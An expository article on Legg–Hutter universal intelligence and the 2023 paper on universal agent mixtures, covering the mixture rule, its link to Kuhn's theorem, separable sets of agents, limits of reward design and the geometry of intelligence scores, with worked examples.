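# Universal agent mixtures and the geometry of Legg–Hutter intelligence

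## What is Legg–Hutter intelligence?

Legg–Hutter intelligence is a mathematical score for an agent's general capability. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed it in the mid-2000s and called it universal intelligence. The score adds up the agent's average reward in each environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but one can prove theorems about it.

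*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), by Samuel Alexander, Len Du, David Quarel and Marcus Hutter, examines how combining several agents into one affects the Legg–Hutter intelligence score. The paper, written for the AISTATS conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, constructs a mixture agent whose score is exactly the weighted average of its members' scores, so their weaknesses don't compound. It then uses this construction to study how scores vary across the space of all possible agents. Most of the definitions come from Legg and Hutter's earlier work.

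### Agents, environments and histories

Legg–Hutter intelligence is set in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment first sends a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. The agent replies with an action from a finite list, the environment sends the next percept, and the loop continues without end. The record of alternating percepts and actions up to any point is called the history.

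One of their examples is a guessing game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses whether the coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. It then observes the number of heads and receives a reward of one dollar if it guessed correctly and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, 1 is correct half the time, and 0 and 2 are each correct a quarter of the time, so an agent that knew the coins were fair would always guess 1. An agent that didn't know this could keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins looked biased.

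Formally, an agent π is a function that takes any history h ending in a percept and returns a probability π(y|h) for each action y. An environment μ is a function that takes the empty history, or any history ending in an action, and returns a probability for each possible next percept.

An agent in this sense lacks some things a programmer would expect, namely a moment when it starts up, a private memory and a random number generator. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a program that checks the system clock when it starts, then plays as one agent if the clock reads AM and as another if it reads PM. Such a program is easy to write, but it has no counterpart in the formal framework, which has no clock. An agent can still behave randomly, because π may give two actions probability 1/2 each. But it cannot toss a coin at the outset, keep the result private and look it up later, because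 it can "remember" only what is in the history.

The function must also cover histories that the agent's choices rule out. For example, if an agent always takes action a first, the function must still assign a distribution to every history that starts with b. Legg and Hutter adopted this convention, and the 2023 paper keeps it because it simplifies many definitions.

### The value of an agent in one environment

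Take an agent, an environment and a history. Multiply together the probability of each percept and each action at the point where it occurs, and the product is the probability that the two of them will generate that history. The expected total reward after t steps is then

V_t(π, μ) = Σ_h R(h) · P(h),

where h runs over all histories of t percepts and t actions, R(h) is the sum of the rewards in h, and P(h) is the probability just described. The value V(π, μ) is the limit of V_t as t grows.

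The limit need not exist. If an environment gives rewards of −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, whatever the agent does, the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, the total never decreases, but it may grow without bound.

Legg and Hutter also worried about long sums because someone must decide how to weigh reward now against reward later. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 per cycle. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. The standard remedy is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. But with a factor of 0.95, the agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for any horizon one picks, some task needs a longer one.

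Legg and Hutter dropped the discount factor and instead required each environment to keep its total reward at or below 1. In one of their examples, the environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. These rewards shrink fast enough to keep the total within the limit.

### From an informal definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter began by surveying existing definitions of intelligence, about 70 of them according to Legg and Veness (2011) in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter distilled these into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

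The formula translates it piece by piece:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The rewards define the goal, since whoever designs an environment decides what to reward. V(π, μ) measures the agent's ability to achieve that goal. The wide range of environments is the set of all computable environments that respect the limit on total reward. Computability is a mild restriction that excludes environments with no finite description but allows chance, because a program can compute the probabilities of a coin toss even though it cannot compute the outcome. The remaining factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is the environment's weight, where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

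Legg and Hutter applied the formula to several agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions paid off after which observations scores higher, because so many environments have at least that much regularity to exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, gets the maximum score more or less by construction, since it assigns the same weights 2^(−K(μ)) to all computable environments as its prior beliefs and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

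### Why simple environments weigh more

Environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would sum to infinity. This does not show that simpler environments should weigh more, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Nothing in the data rules out 58, but examiners would mark it wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces a similar problem, and Legg and Hutter want a score that rewards it, on average, for assuming the simple explanation. They accept that this assumption is sometimes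 wrong. In one of their stories, a stranger lays out $10 notes and hands you one each time you say "yes", until the thirteenth "yes", when he shoots you. A player who missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived, but that would not make the player intelligent.

Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most long irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives a little under one millionth. The program lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, so the score also depends on it to some extent.

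An environment can be complex in this sense and still be as easy as possible. Legg and Hutter describe one with intricate observations in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. The environment has a tiny weight because its program is long.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the mathematics. The objection has some merit, because the fact that test-setters favour simple patterns doesn't by itself show that this preference is part of what intelligence is. But it matters little for the 2023 theorems, because most of them hold for other weights too.

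### Why the sum converges and why nobody can compute it

The sum has infinitely many terms, but it converges because the reference machine does not allow one valid program to be the beginning of another. If coin tosses supply the machine's input, one bit per toss, the chance that they spell out a particular program of length n is 2^(−n). Because no program begins another, at most one can come up, so the chances add up to at most 1. For instance, if the only programs were 0, 10 and 11, the sum would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) use just one shortest program per environment, so they too add up to at most 1. In Legg and Hutter's version, each value lies between 0 and 1, so the score does too. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, note that the convergence is absolute, so the order of the environments does not affect the total.

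Computing the total is another matter, and the obstacle is K. To find the shortest program for something, one would have to run all the short candidates and see which of them produce it. Some never halt, and no general method can tell which. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) sets out a proof that no cleverer method exists either. The idea behind it is short. Suppose a program could compute K for every string. Then one could write another that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity of at least one million. That second program consists of some fixed instructions plus the number one million, which takes only a few dozen bits to write down. If the instructions run to a few thousand bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, and yet it prints a string that no program so short can print. (If the instructions are longer than that,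 choose a bigger number.)

One can still approximate K from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and lowering the estimate whenever a shorter program produces the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

Legg and Veness built a practical test by sampling instead. They generated random programs bit by bit, which made short programs come up more often, so they could average an agent's reward over the sample without weighting it separately. They had to cut off any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle; about 90% stayed within the limit. They also replaced the cap on total reward with trials of fixed length, because there is no practical way to tell whether a program respects the cap. The test produces a usable number, but it measures a somewhat different quantity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026)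 still identifies the central problem as the fact that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

### Weighted intelligence measures

Alexander and colleagues work with a wider class of scores. A weighted intelligence measure is any function of the form

Υ(π) = Σ_μ w_μ · V(π, μ),

where the weights w_μ are fixed numbers, none of them negative, and the sum converges for every agent. Legg–Hutter intelligence is the main example, with w_μ = 2^(−K(μ)). A reader who distrusts Occam's razor can put in other weights. Someone who cares only about chess can give every other environment weight zero.

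The 2023 paper also allows negative rewards, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. Its rewards range from −1 to 1, whereas Legg and Hutter's ranged from 0 to 1. Alexander and Hutter had made the same change two years earlier, and they justified it with Legg and Hutter's own wish for a space of environments "as large as possible". Under this change, an agent can have negative intelligence. Alexander and Hutter defend this by arguing that if the score measures how well an agent extracts reward, an agent that reliably extracts punishment should score below zero. Negative rewards also allow running totals to oscillate, as in the −1, +1 example, so the paper admits only what it calls well-behaved environments. These are computable, use rational probabilities, and give every agent a value that exists and lies between −1 and 1.

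### Two matching games

A simple example of a weighted intelligence measure uses two actions, a and b, and two environments, game A and game B. Both games start with the same blank percept and a reward of 0. Game A then gives a reward of 0.1 for each of the agent's first ten actions that is a, and game B does the same for b. All later rewards are 0, so the agent's value in each game stops changing after the reward for the tenth action. Each game has weight 1/2, and every other environment has weight 0.

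| Agent | Value in game A | Value in game B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a or b with probability 1/2 at every turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a first, then b if unpaid | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The first three agents get the same score, even though two are perfect in one game and useless in the other, while the third is mediocre in both.

The last agent learns from its first reward. It starts by playing a, then keeps playing a if the reward is 0.1 and switches to b for good if the reward is 0. In game A it earns the full 1. In game B it misses the first reward but collects the other nine, earning 0.9, so its score is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The first reward stays in the history, where the function can use it at every later turn, so the agent needs no hidden memory.

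No agent can do better. The first percept is the same in both games, so the first action, however the agent picks it, earns 0.1 in one game and nothing in the other. Each of the nine later actions can earn at most 0.1 in each game. The two values therefore total at most 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, and half of that is 0.95.

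## How can agents be mixed so that the mixture scores their average?

Alexander and colleagues combine agents by lottery, an idea they borrow from sortition, the practice ancient Athens used to fill many public offices. Each agent gets a lottery weight, and the weights add up to 1. The lottery picks one agent at the start, and that agent chooses every action from then on. If two agents would earn 0.8 and 0.2 in some environment and each has weight 1/2, the lottery earns 0.5 on average.

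A programmer could build such a mixture in a few lines by drawing a random number at start-up and storing it, but a formal agent has no private memory to store it in. Alexander and Hutter had already described an agent that flips a coin and then commits to one of two ways of playing, but they relied on "probabilistic intuition" for its score. The 2023 paper constructs a formal agent that provably scores the average.

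### The mixture rule

For a member i and a history h, let P_i(h) be the product of the probabilities that the member gives to the actions in h. This product leaves out the probabilities of the percepts, which the definition of value included. If the lottery weights are w_i, the mixture agent plays action y after history h with probability

Σ_i w_i P_i(hy) / Σ_i w_i P_i(h),

where hy is the history h followed by y. The denominator is the chance that a member drawn by lottery would have taken all the actions so far, given the percepts. The numerator is the chance that it would have taken those actions and then y.

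The rule is easier to understand as Bayesian updating. Since P_i(hy) is P_i(h) times π_i(y|h), the same probability equals

Σ_i b_i(h) · π_i(y|h), with b_i(h) = w_i P_i(h) / Σ_j w_j P_j(h).

Here b_i(h) is the probability that member i won the draw, given the actions so far. An observer who knows all the members but missed the draw could compute it by starting with the lottery weights and raising her estimate for members that were more likely than average to take the actions she sees. The mixture agent plays each action with the probability she would predict. No draw ever takes place, and the agent doesn't need a stored result because it can compute these probabilities from its own past actions, which are all in the history.

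For example, suppose one member always plays a, the other always plays b, and they have equal weights. The mixture's first action is a or b, each with probability 1/2. If it plays a, the probability of the second member drops to 0, and the mixture plays a forever. A history in which b follows a is impossible for both members, so the formula would give 0/0. The function must still return something for such a history, and Alexander and colleagues make it give every action the same probability. Any other choice would work as well, because the mixture never reaches such a history.

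### A worked example

Suppose one member of the mixture plays action a with probability 0.9 at every turn, and the other plays it with probability 0.2. Both play b otherwise. With equal weights, the mixture plays a on the first turn with probability (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55.

If the mixture's first action is a, the probability that the first member is acting rises from 1/2 to 0.45/0.55 = 9/11. The chance of a second a is therefore 9/11 × 0.9 + 2/11 × 0.2 = 17/22, or about 0.77. If the first action is b, the other member is more likely to be acting, and the chance of a on the second turn falls to 5/18, or about 0.28.

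Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if the first two actions are both a, and 0 otherwise. The members' expected rewards are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.2² = 0.04. The mixture's expected reward is 0.55 × 17/22 = 0.425, the average of the two.

A simpler rule would be to toss a fresh coin at every turn and copy whichever member it picks. This needs no memory either, but it gives a different result. The agent plays a with probability 0.55 on both turns, so it earns only 0.55² = 0.3025. It does worse than the average because it often copies one member on the first turn and the other on the second. In an environment that pays 1 for one a and one b, in either order, the same inconsistency helps:

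| Agent | Average reward if two a's pay | Average reward if one of each pays |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a with probability 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Plays a with probability 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Mixture | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| Fresh coin at every turn | 0.3025 | 0.495 |

The mixture matches the average in both columns. The fresh coin misses it in both, and in the second it beats both members.

### Why the mixture always scores the average

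The proof first shows that the mixture's own product of action probabilities, P_mix(h), equals Σ_i w_i P_i(h) for every history. It builds the history up one item at a time:

- The empty history contains no actions, so every product is 1. The weights add up to 1, so the average is 1 too.
- Adding a percept changes nothing, because the products count only actions.
- Adding an action y to a history g multiplies P_mix(g) by the mixture's probability of playing y, which is Σ_i w_i P_i(gy) / Σ_i w_i P_i(g). The claim already holds for g, so P_mix(g) equals the denominator. The two cancel and leave Σ_i w_i P_i(gy), as required.

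If the denominator is 0, every member gives g probability 0, because all the weights are positive. Both sides of the equation then stay at 0 whatever the mixture does next.

The other steps follow quickly. The full probability of a history is the product for its actions times the product for its percepts. The second product depends only on the environment and is the same for every member, so the full probabilities average as well. The expected reward after t steps is a finite sum of each history's total reward times its full probability, so it averages too. The average survives as t grows without limit, provided that each member's value exists. Finally, the score adds up these values with fixed environment weights, which gives

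Υ(mixture) = Σ_i w_i Υ(π_i).

The result holds for every choice of environment weights, even one that favours complicated environments. It does require the environment to respond only to the history. An opponent that could read the agent's program might treat a committed player differently from a randomising one, and then the percept probabilities would no longer be the same for every member. The framework excludes such opponents by definition.

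### Kuhn's theorem

In 1953, Harold Kuhn proved a closely related result for games that unfold move by move. A player in such a game can use a mixed strategy, drawing a complete plan at random before the game and following it, or a behaviour strategy, randomising separately at each decision. The two are equivalent if, for every mixed strategy, some behaviour strategy reaches each point in the game with the same probability. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, explain that this holds if and only if the game has perfect recall, which means that players remember everything they knew and did at earlier moves.

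The lottery over agents corresponds to the mixed strategy, and the mixture agent corresponds to the matching behaviour strategy. Perfect recall holds because the agent receives the entire history at every turn. Alexander and colleagues don't cite Kuhn, but the first step of their proof is essentially one direction of Kuhn's theorem, so the existence of the mixture agent is less surprising than their paper suggests. They add the step from probabilities to intelligence scores, and the theorems they derive from it.

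The construction fails without recall. Suppose a player chooses between a and b twice but forgets the first choice before making the second. A lottery between "always a" and "always b" produces two a's half the time and two b's half the time. To reproduce this move by move, the player would have to play a with probability p on the first choice and q on the second, where pq = 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2. These equations imply that p + q = 1, but then pq is at most 1/4. So agents that react only to their latest observation cannot, in general, use the mixture rule.

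The memory also has to be accurate. Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who are unaware of some possible moves, and they need an extra condition to exclude players who invent past events to explain how they got where they are.

### Mixing to predict oneself

Hutter also worked on an agent that uses the same formula for another purpose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an alternative to AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, which are agents in the sense used here. It updates the weights according to how accurately each policy predicts Self-AIXI's actions (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*). This is the Bayesian form of the mixture rule, except that the mixture may have infinitely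 many members. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) likens this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as the mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate instead of drawing one from the mixture. Suppose it knows that playing a twice earns a reward of 1, and its mixture contains the two members from the worked example. Playing a first has an estimated reward of 17/22, the chance that the mixture would play a again, while playing b first has an estimated reward of 0. Self-AIXI therefore plays a. On the second turn, a is worth 1 and b is worth 0, so it plays a again and earns 1. The mixture alone would earn 0.425 on average, and its better member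 0.81. Self-AIXI does better because it chooses the best action at each turn.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, consider some of the assumptions unjustified. They fix the argument by making the agent occasionally act at random. Its performance then ends up within a small margin of the best possible, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random.

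### Does mixing avoid emergent behaviour?

Alexander and colleagues present their mixture as a safe way to combine agents. They say it "avoids unexpected emergent behavior", because the members' weaknesses cannot compound.

This is correct for expected reward, as the paper specifies, but agents with the same average can have very different spreads of outcomes. In game A, the matching game that rewards a, a lottery between "always a" and "always b" earns either 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5. An agent that picks an action at random on every turn has the same average but usually earns close to 0.5. Someone who worries about the worst case would prefer the second agent, even though the two have the same value.

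By the theorem, a mixture's score is an average of its members' scores, so no mixture scores higher than its best member. This is because the weights move towards members that were likely to take the actions so far, not towards members that get more reward. Suppose the lottery between "always a" and "always b" starts with a in game B, which rewards only b. It gets no reward, but it has settled on "always a" and will never switch. Over the two games it scores 0.5, while the adaptive agent that switches after an unrewarded first action scores 0.95. Rewards can still affect the weights indirectly when members react to them differently, but a member never loses weight just because its actions got no reward.

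We can learn little about teamwork from the theorem, although Alexander and colleagues introduce their paper as a study of "collective intelligent behaviour". The members of a mixture never share information, divide up work or correct each other's mistakes. The mixture is more useful as a baseline. If a real team scores above the weighted average of its members, the surplus must come from something other than picking a member at random.

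### Scores that do not average

The theorem requires a score that is a weighted sum of expected rewards, and some plausible scores, such as the absolute value of Υ, are not. Alexander and Hutter discuss this alternative, comparing an agent with a very negative Υ to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test. This is as hard as getting every answer right, so one might assume the person meant to do it and call them intelligent. Alexander and Hutter regard the two measures as equally valid. Υ measures performance, while its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently in one direction, up or down.

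An equal-weight mixture of two agents with Υ scores of 0.6 and −0.6 has a Υ of 0. If capability is measured by the absolute value of Υ, each agent scores 0.6 but the mixture scores 0. The mixture was supposed to avoid surprises like this, where combining two capable agents produces an incapable one.

Other scores err in the opposite direction, rating a mixture above the average of its members. Suppose a test has two domains, and an agent's score is the geometric mean of its expected results, the square root of their product. Two specialists with results of (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0. An equal lottery between them has an expected result of 1/2 in each domain, so it scores √(1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2, even though whichever specialist is drawn will fail one domain completely. If the geometric mean were calculated for each draw and then averaged, the lottery would score 0. With a weighted sum, averaging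 over the draws before or after combining the domains gives the same score.

Researchers disagree about which kind of score suits artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides cognition into ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory storage, and gives each a weight of 10%. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. If these are treated as expected scores, the averaging rule applies, and a system that used a fair coin flip to pick one of the two models for the whole test would have an expected score of 42%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a total can hide a critical failure. For example, a system could score 90% overall with 0% for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They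 therefore recommend reporting all ten domain scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the formula itself, because a plain average allows strength in one domain to make up for total failure in another. The proposed replacement is the generalised mean,

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p),

where s_1 to s_n are the domain scores. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean. The lower p is, the more a weak domain pulls down the result. By Fourati's calculation, GPT-5 gets 58% at p = 1, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24%.

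These lower figures need some caution. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth of the full score, and the 16% depends heavily on that choice. A floor of one thousandth would give about 31%, and one billionth about 8%.

Fourati's objection doesn't depend on these numbers, though. It applies equally to Legg–Hutter intelligence, because success in one environment can make up for failure in another. That is why "always a", "always b" and the random player all score 0.5 over the two matching games. Different weights would change how much success is needed to offset a given failure, but would not prevent the offsetting. Preventing it would mean giving up the averaging theorem. If a score depends only on expected results and every mixture gets exactly the average of its members' scores, a gain in one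 domain can always offset a loss in another, as long as both domains count towards the score.

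## What shape does an intelligence measure have over the space of agents?

An intelligence measure is like a landscape in which each agent is a point and its score is the height at that point. The averaging rule for mixtures restricts the landscape's shape, including which heights can occur.

### A gap that mixing fills

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a measure with a large gap in its scores. They use an environment in which starting with action a leads permanently to "heaven", which has a value of 1, and starting with action b leads permanently to "hell", which has a value of 0. They choose the reference machine so that this environment carries at least 99.9% of the weight. An agent that starts with a then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with b scores below 0.001. No agent scores in between, because Leike and Hutter consider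 only deterministic agents.

Randomised agents can score anywhere in the gap. If one agent scores H and another scores L, a mixture that gives the first a weight of w scores wH + (1 − w)L. The mixture reaches any target s between L and H when w = (s − L)/(H − L). The scores of all agents therefore form an unbroken interval, whatever the environment weights. But a score of 0.5 here doesn't indicate middling ability, because an equal mixture of the two agents goes to heaven half the time and to hell the other half.

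### Which sets of agents can an environment separate?

Suppose we divide all agents into two groups, the insiders, which belong to some set, and the outsiders, which do not. Alexander and colleagues define two ways in which an environment can tell the groups apart:

- The set is discernable if, in some environment, no insider has the same value as any outsider.
- The set is separable if, in some environment, every insider has a higher value than every outsider, or every insider has a lower one.

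In both cases the environment need not be computable, but it must give every agent a value. Separable sets are always discernable, but the converse fails. The paper's theorem is that a set is separable exactly when it is discernable and both the set and its complement are closed under mixtures.

To prove this, suppose that every insider has a higher value than every outsider in some environment. A mixture of insiders has a value at least as high as the lowest of theirs, so its value is higher than any outsider's, and the mixture must be an insider. By the same reasoning, a mixture of outsiders is an outsider. The argument also works if every insider has a lower value than every outsider.

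Now suppose the set is discernable and both groups are closed under mixtures. Take an environment in which no insider ties with an outsider. If it fails to separate the groups, then some agent from one group has a value between those of two agents from the other. Say an insider has a value of 0.5 and two outsiders have 0.2 and 0.8. An equal mixture of the two outsiders is also an outsider, and its value is 0.5, which ties with the insider. For other values, a mixture with different weights produces the tie. This contradicts the assumption that there are no ties, so the environment separates the groups.

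For example, suppose x is a fixed first percept with a reward of 0, and a and b are the only actions. One environment always starts with x, gives a reward of 1 if the first action is a, and gives no other reward. An agent's value in this environment is the probability that it takes action a after x.

- Agents that play a after x with probability above 1/2 are separable, because this environment puts all of them above 1/2 and everyone else at or below it.
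- Agents that play a after x with probability exactly 1/2 are discernable, because only they have a value of 1/2. They are not separable. "Always a" and "always b" are both outsiders, but their equal mixture is an insider.
- Deterministic agents are not separable, because a mixture of "always a" and "always b" randomises its first action.

Deterministic agents are not even discernable, because a randomised agent can have the same value as a deterministic one. For any three deterministic agents that behave differently, mixing two of them can produce such a randomised agent. If all three values differ, some mixture of the highest and lowest agents has the same value as the middle one. If two of the values are equal, a mixture of those two agents also has that value.

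The theorem needs discernability as a separate condition. Suppose we rank agents by their chance of opening with a, and break ties by their chance of playing a twice in a row. The insiders are the agents with an opening chance above 1/2, plus those at exactly 1/2 whose chance of two a's is above 1/4. Insiders and outsiders are each closed under mixtures, because a mixture's chances are weighted averages of its members' chances. Yet no environment separates the two groups. To break ties, the reward must depend on the second chance, but then a large difference in that chance will outweigh a sufficiently small difference in the first.

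### What rewards can and cannot incentivise

The designer of a reward scheme would like every acceptable agent to earn more than every unacceptable one. This is possible only if the acceptable agents form a separable set. Finding acceptable agents whose mixture is unacceptable, or unacceptable agents whose mixture is acceptable, therefore shows that no reward scheme can do this. Alexander and colleagues compare this method to the pumping lemma, a standard tool in computer science for showing that certain simple machines cannot recognise a given language.

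*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example. It shows that no Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. By the mixture theorem, even rewards that depend on the whole history cannot separate such players. "Always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" are all unacceptable, but an equal mixture of them is equally likely to play any of the three on its first move.

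Other known limits on rewards come from the Markov restriction. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. No Markov reward makes the four suitable policies better than all others. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, the sets included some that no Markov reward could express.

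A richer description of the state can help. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple construction of this kind resolves a related counterexample, in which the agent must choose different actions in two states. For the grid, an environment with access to the whole history could penalize the agent the first time it turns, so that agents that never turn would score higher than those that sometimes do. Lotteries between the four directions would also count as acceptable. A richer state can't fix the problem of the random first move, because history-based rewards also obey the averaging rule.

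Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves a close counterpart of the theorem for finite environments and finite lists of good and bad policies. Miura describes each policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A single reward can put all the good policies above a threshold and all the bad ones below it exactly when no weighted average of the good descriptions equals a weighted average of the bad ones. Miura needs no separate discernability condition because, when the weighted averages of two finite lists never coincide, there is always a gap between them where a flat boundary fits. Alexander and colleagues also allow infinite sets of agents, which can come arbitrarily close to each other without overlapping, as in the tie-breaking example, so they must assume discernability. Their theorem is therefore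 more useful for proving that a goal is impossible than for finding a reward that achieves it.

The limit applies to a single score. Miura also considers several rewards at once, each with its own minimum. Two rewards are enough to single out the agents that play a with probability exactly 1/2. One gives 1 for a, the other gives 1 for b, and only those agents average at least 1/2 on both.

### Strict local extrema are deterministic

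To ask about peaks and valleys, we need a distance between agents. Alexander and colleagues use the largest difference between the probabilities that two agents give to any action after any history:

d(π, ρ) = sup |π(y|h) − ρ(y|h)|,

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all histories h and actions y. An agent that plays a with probability 0.6 at every turn is 0.01 away from one that plays it with probability 0.61. Two agents that disagree completely after just one history are at distance 1, even if that history is very unlikely.

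Alexander and colleagues prove that any strict local maximum or minimum of the intelligence measure is deterministic on every history possible for it. A strict local maximum is an agent that scores higher than every other agent within some small distance, not counting those that act identically to it on all possible histories, and a strict local minimum scores lower than all of them. A history is possible for an agent if the agent gives positive probability to every action in it, whether or not any environment would send the percepts.

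The proof nudges the agent in two opposite directions. Suppose that an agent π randomises after some possible history h, playing a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. Let π⁺ play a there with probability 0.61 and π⁻ with probability 0.59, and let both copy π everywhere else. An equal mixture of π⁺ and π⁻ behaves just like π. The two nudged agents are identical until h, so the mixture still gives them equal weight when it gets there, and it plays a with probability (0.61 + 0.59)/2 = 0.6. Its weights may shift afterwards, but this has no effect because the two agents act identically from then on. By the averaging rule,

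Υ(π) = ½Υ(π⁺) + ½Υ(π⁻).

The two nudged agents therefore cannot both score lower than π or both score higher. If one scores 0.002 lower, the other scores 0.002 higher. The nudges can be as small as we like, so π is neither a strict local maximum nor a strict local minimum.

The same reasoning works for any way of splitting the agent's probabilities at one history. If π plays a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4 at that history, its score is 0.6 times the score of the version that always plays a there, plus 0.4 times the score of the version that always plays b there. Alexander and colleagues state this general result as a separate proposition, which is more useful than the theorem about extrema.

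### Ties

The theorem describes strict extrema but doesn't prove that any exist. An agent is not a strict extremum if, after even one possible history, it could switch from action a to action b without changing its score. Playing b there with probability 0.001 would then also leave the score unchanged, so the agent would have a neighbour with the same score.

Over the two matching games, for instance, nothing the agent does after its tenth action affects the score. Every agent therefore ties with others, so there are no strict extrema and the theorem is vacuously true. Legg–Hutter intelligence gives weight to every environment in its class, so each later action matters in some of them. The effects could still cancel, and Alexander and colleagues do not rule this out. Leike and Hutter even prove that, for agents with a finite lifetime, all policies tie on a certain contrived reference machine.

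Ties also allow a randomised agent to be among the best. In the matching games, the agent that starts with a and switches to b if it gets no reward scores 0.95, the highest possible. So does its mirror image, which starts with b. An equal mixture of the two chooses its first action at random and also scores 0.95.

### Local and global maxima

A local maximum need not be the best agent overall. Consider an environment that pays 0.5 if the first action is a. If the first action is b, it pays 1 if the second is also b, and 0 if the second is a. Let p be the probability that an agent plays b first, and q the probability that it plays b again after b. Its expected reward is

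0.5(1 − p) + pq.

Take an agent that plays a first and would play a after b, so that p and q are both 0. It earns 0.5. Raising p slightly means giving up a sure 0.5 for a bet that pays off with probability q, which is a bad trade as long as q is below 1/2. Raising q alone changes nothing, because the agent never gets to use it. No small change helps, yet an agent that plays b twice earns 1. (The first agent is not a strict local maximum, because what it does after the second turn makes no difference.)

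Mixing can avoid this problem. The mixture in the table gives the original agent a weight of 99% and the agent that plays b twice a weight of 1%. The table compares it with an agent that averages the two agents' action probabilities after every history.

| Agent | Chance of b first | Chance of b after b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plays b twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture, 99% to 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
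| Averaged probabilities, 99% to 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4951 |

The mixture improves on the original agent because it rarely starts with b, but when it does, it copies the only member that could have done so. The original agent would play a after a b, so the distance between it and the mixture is 1, the maximum. An agent can therefore be a local maximum under the paper's distance even though mixing in 1% of a better agent raises its score.

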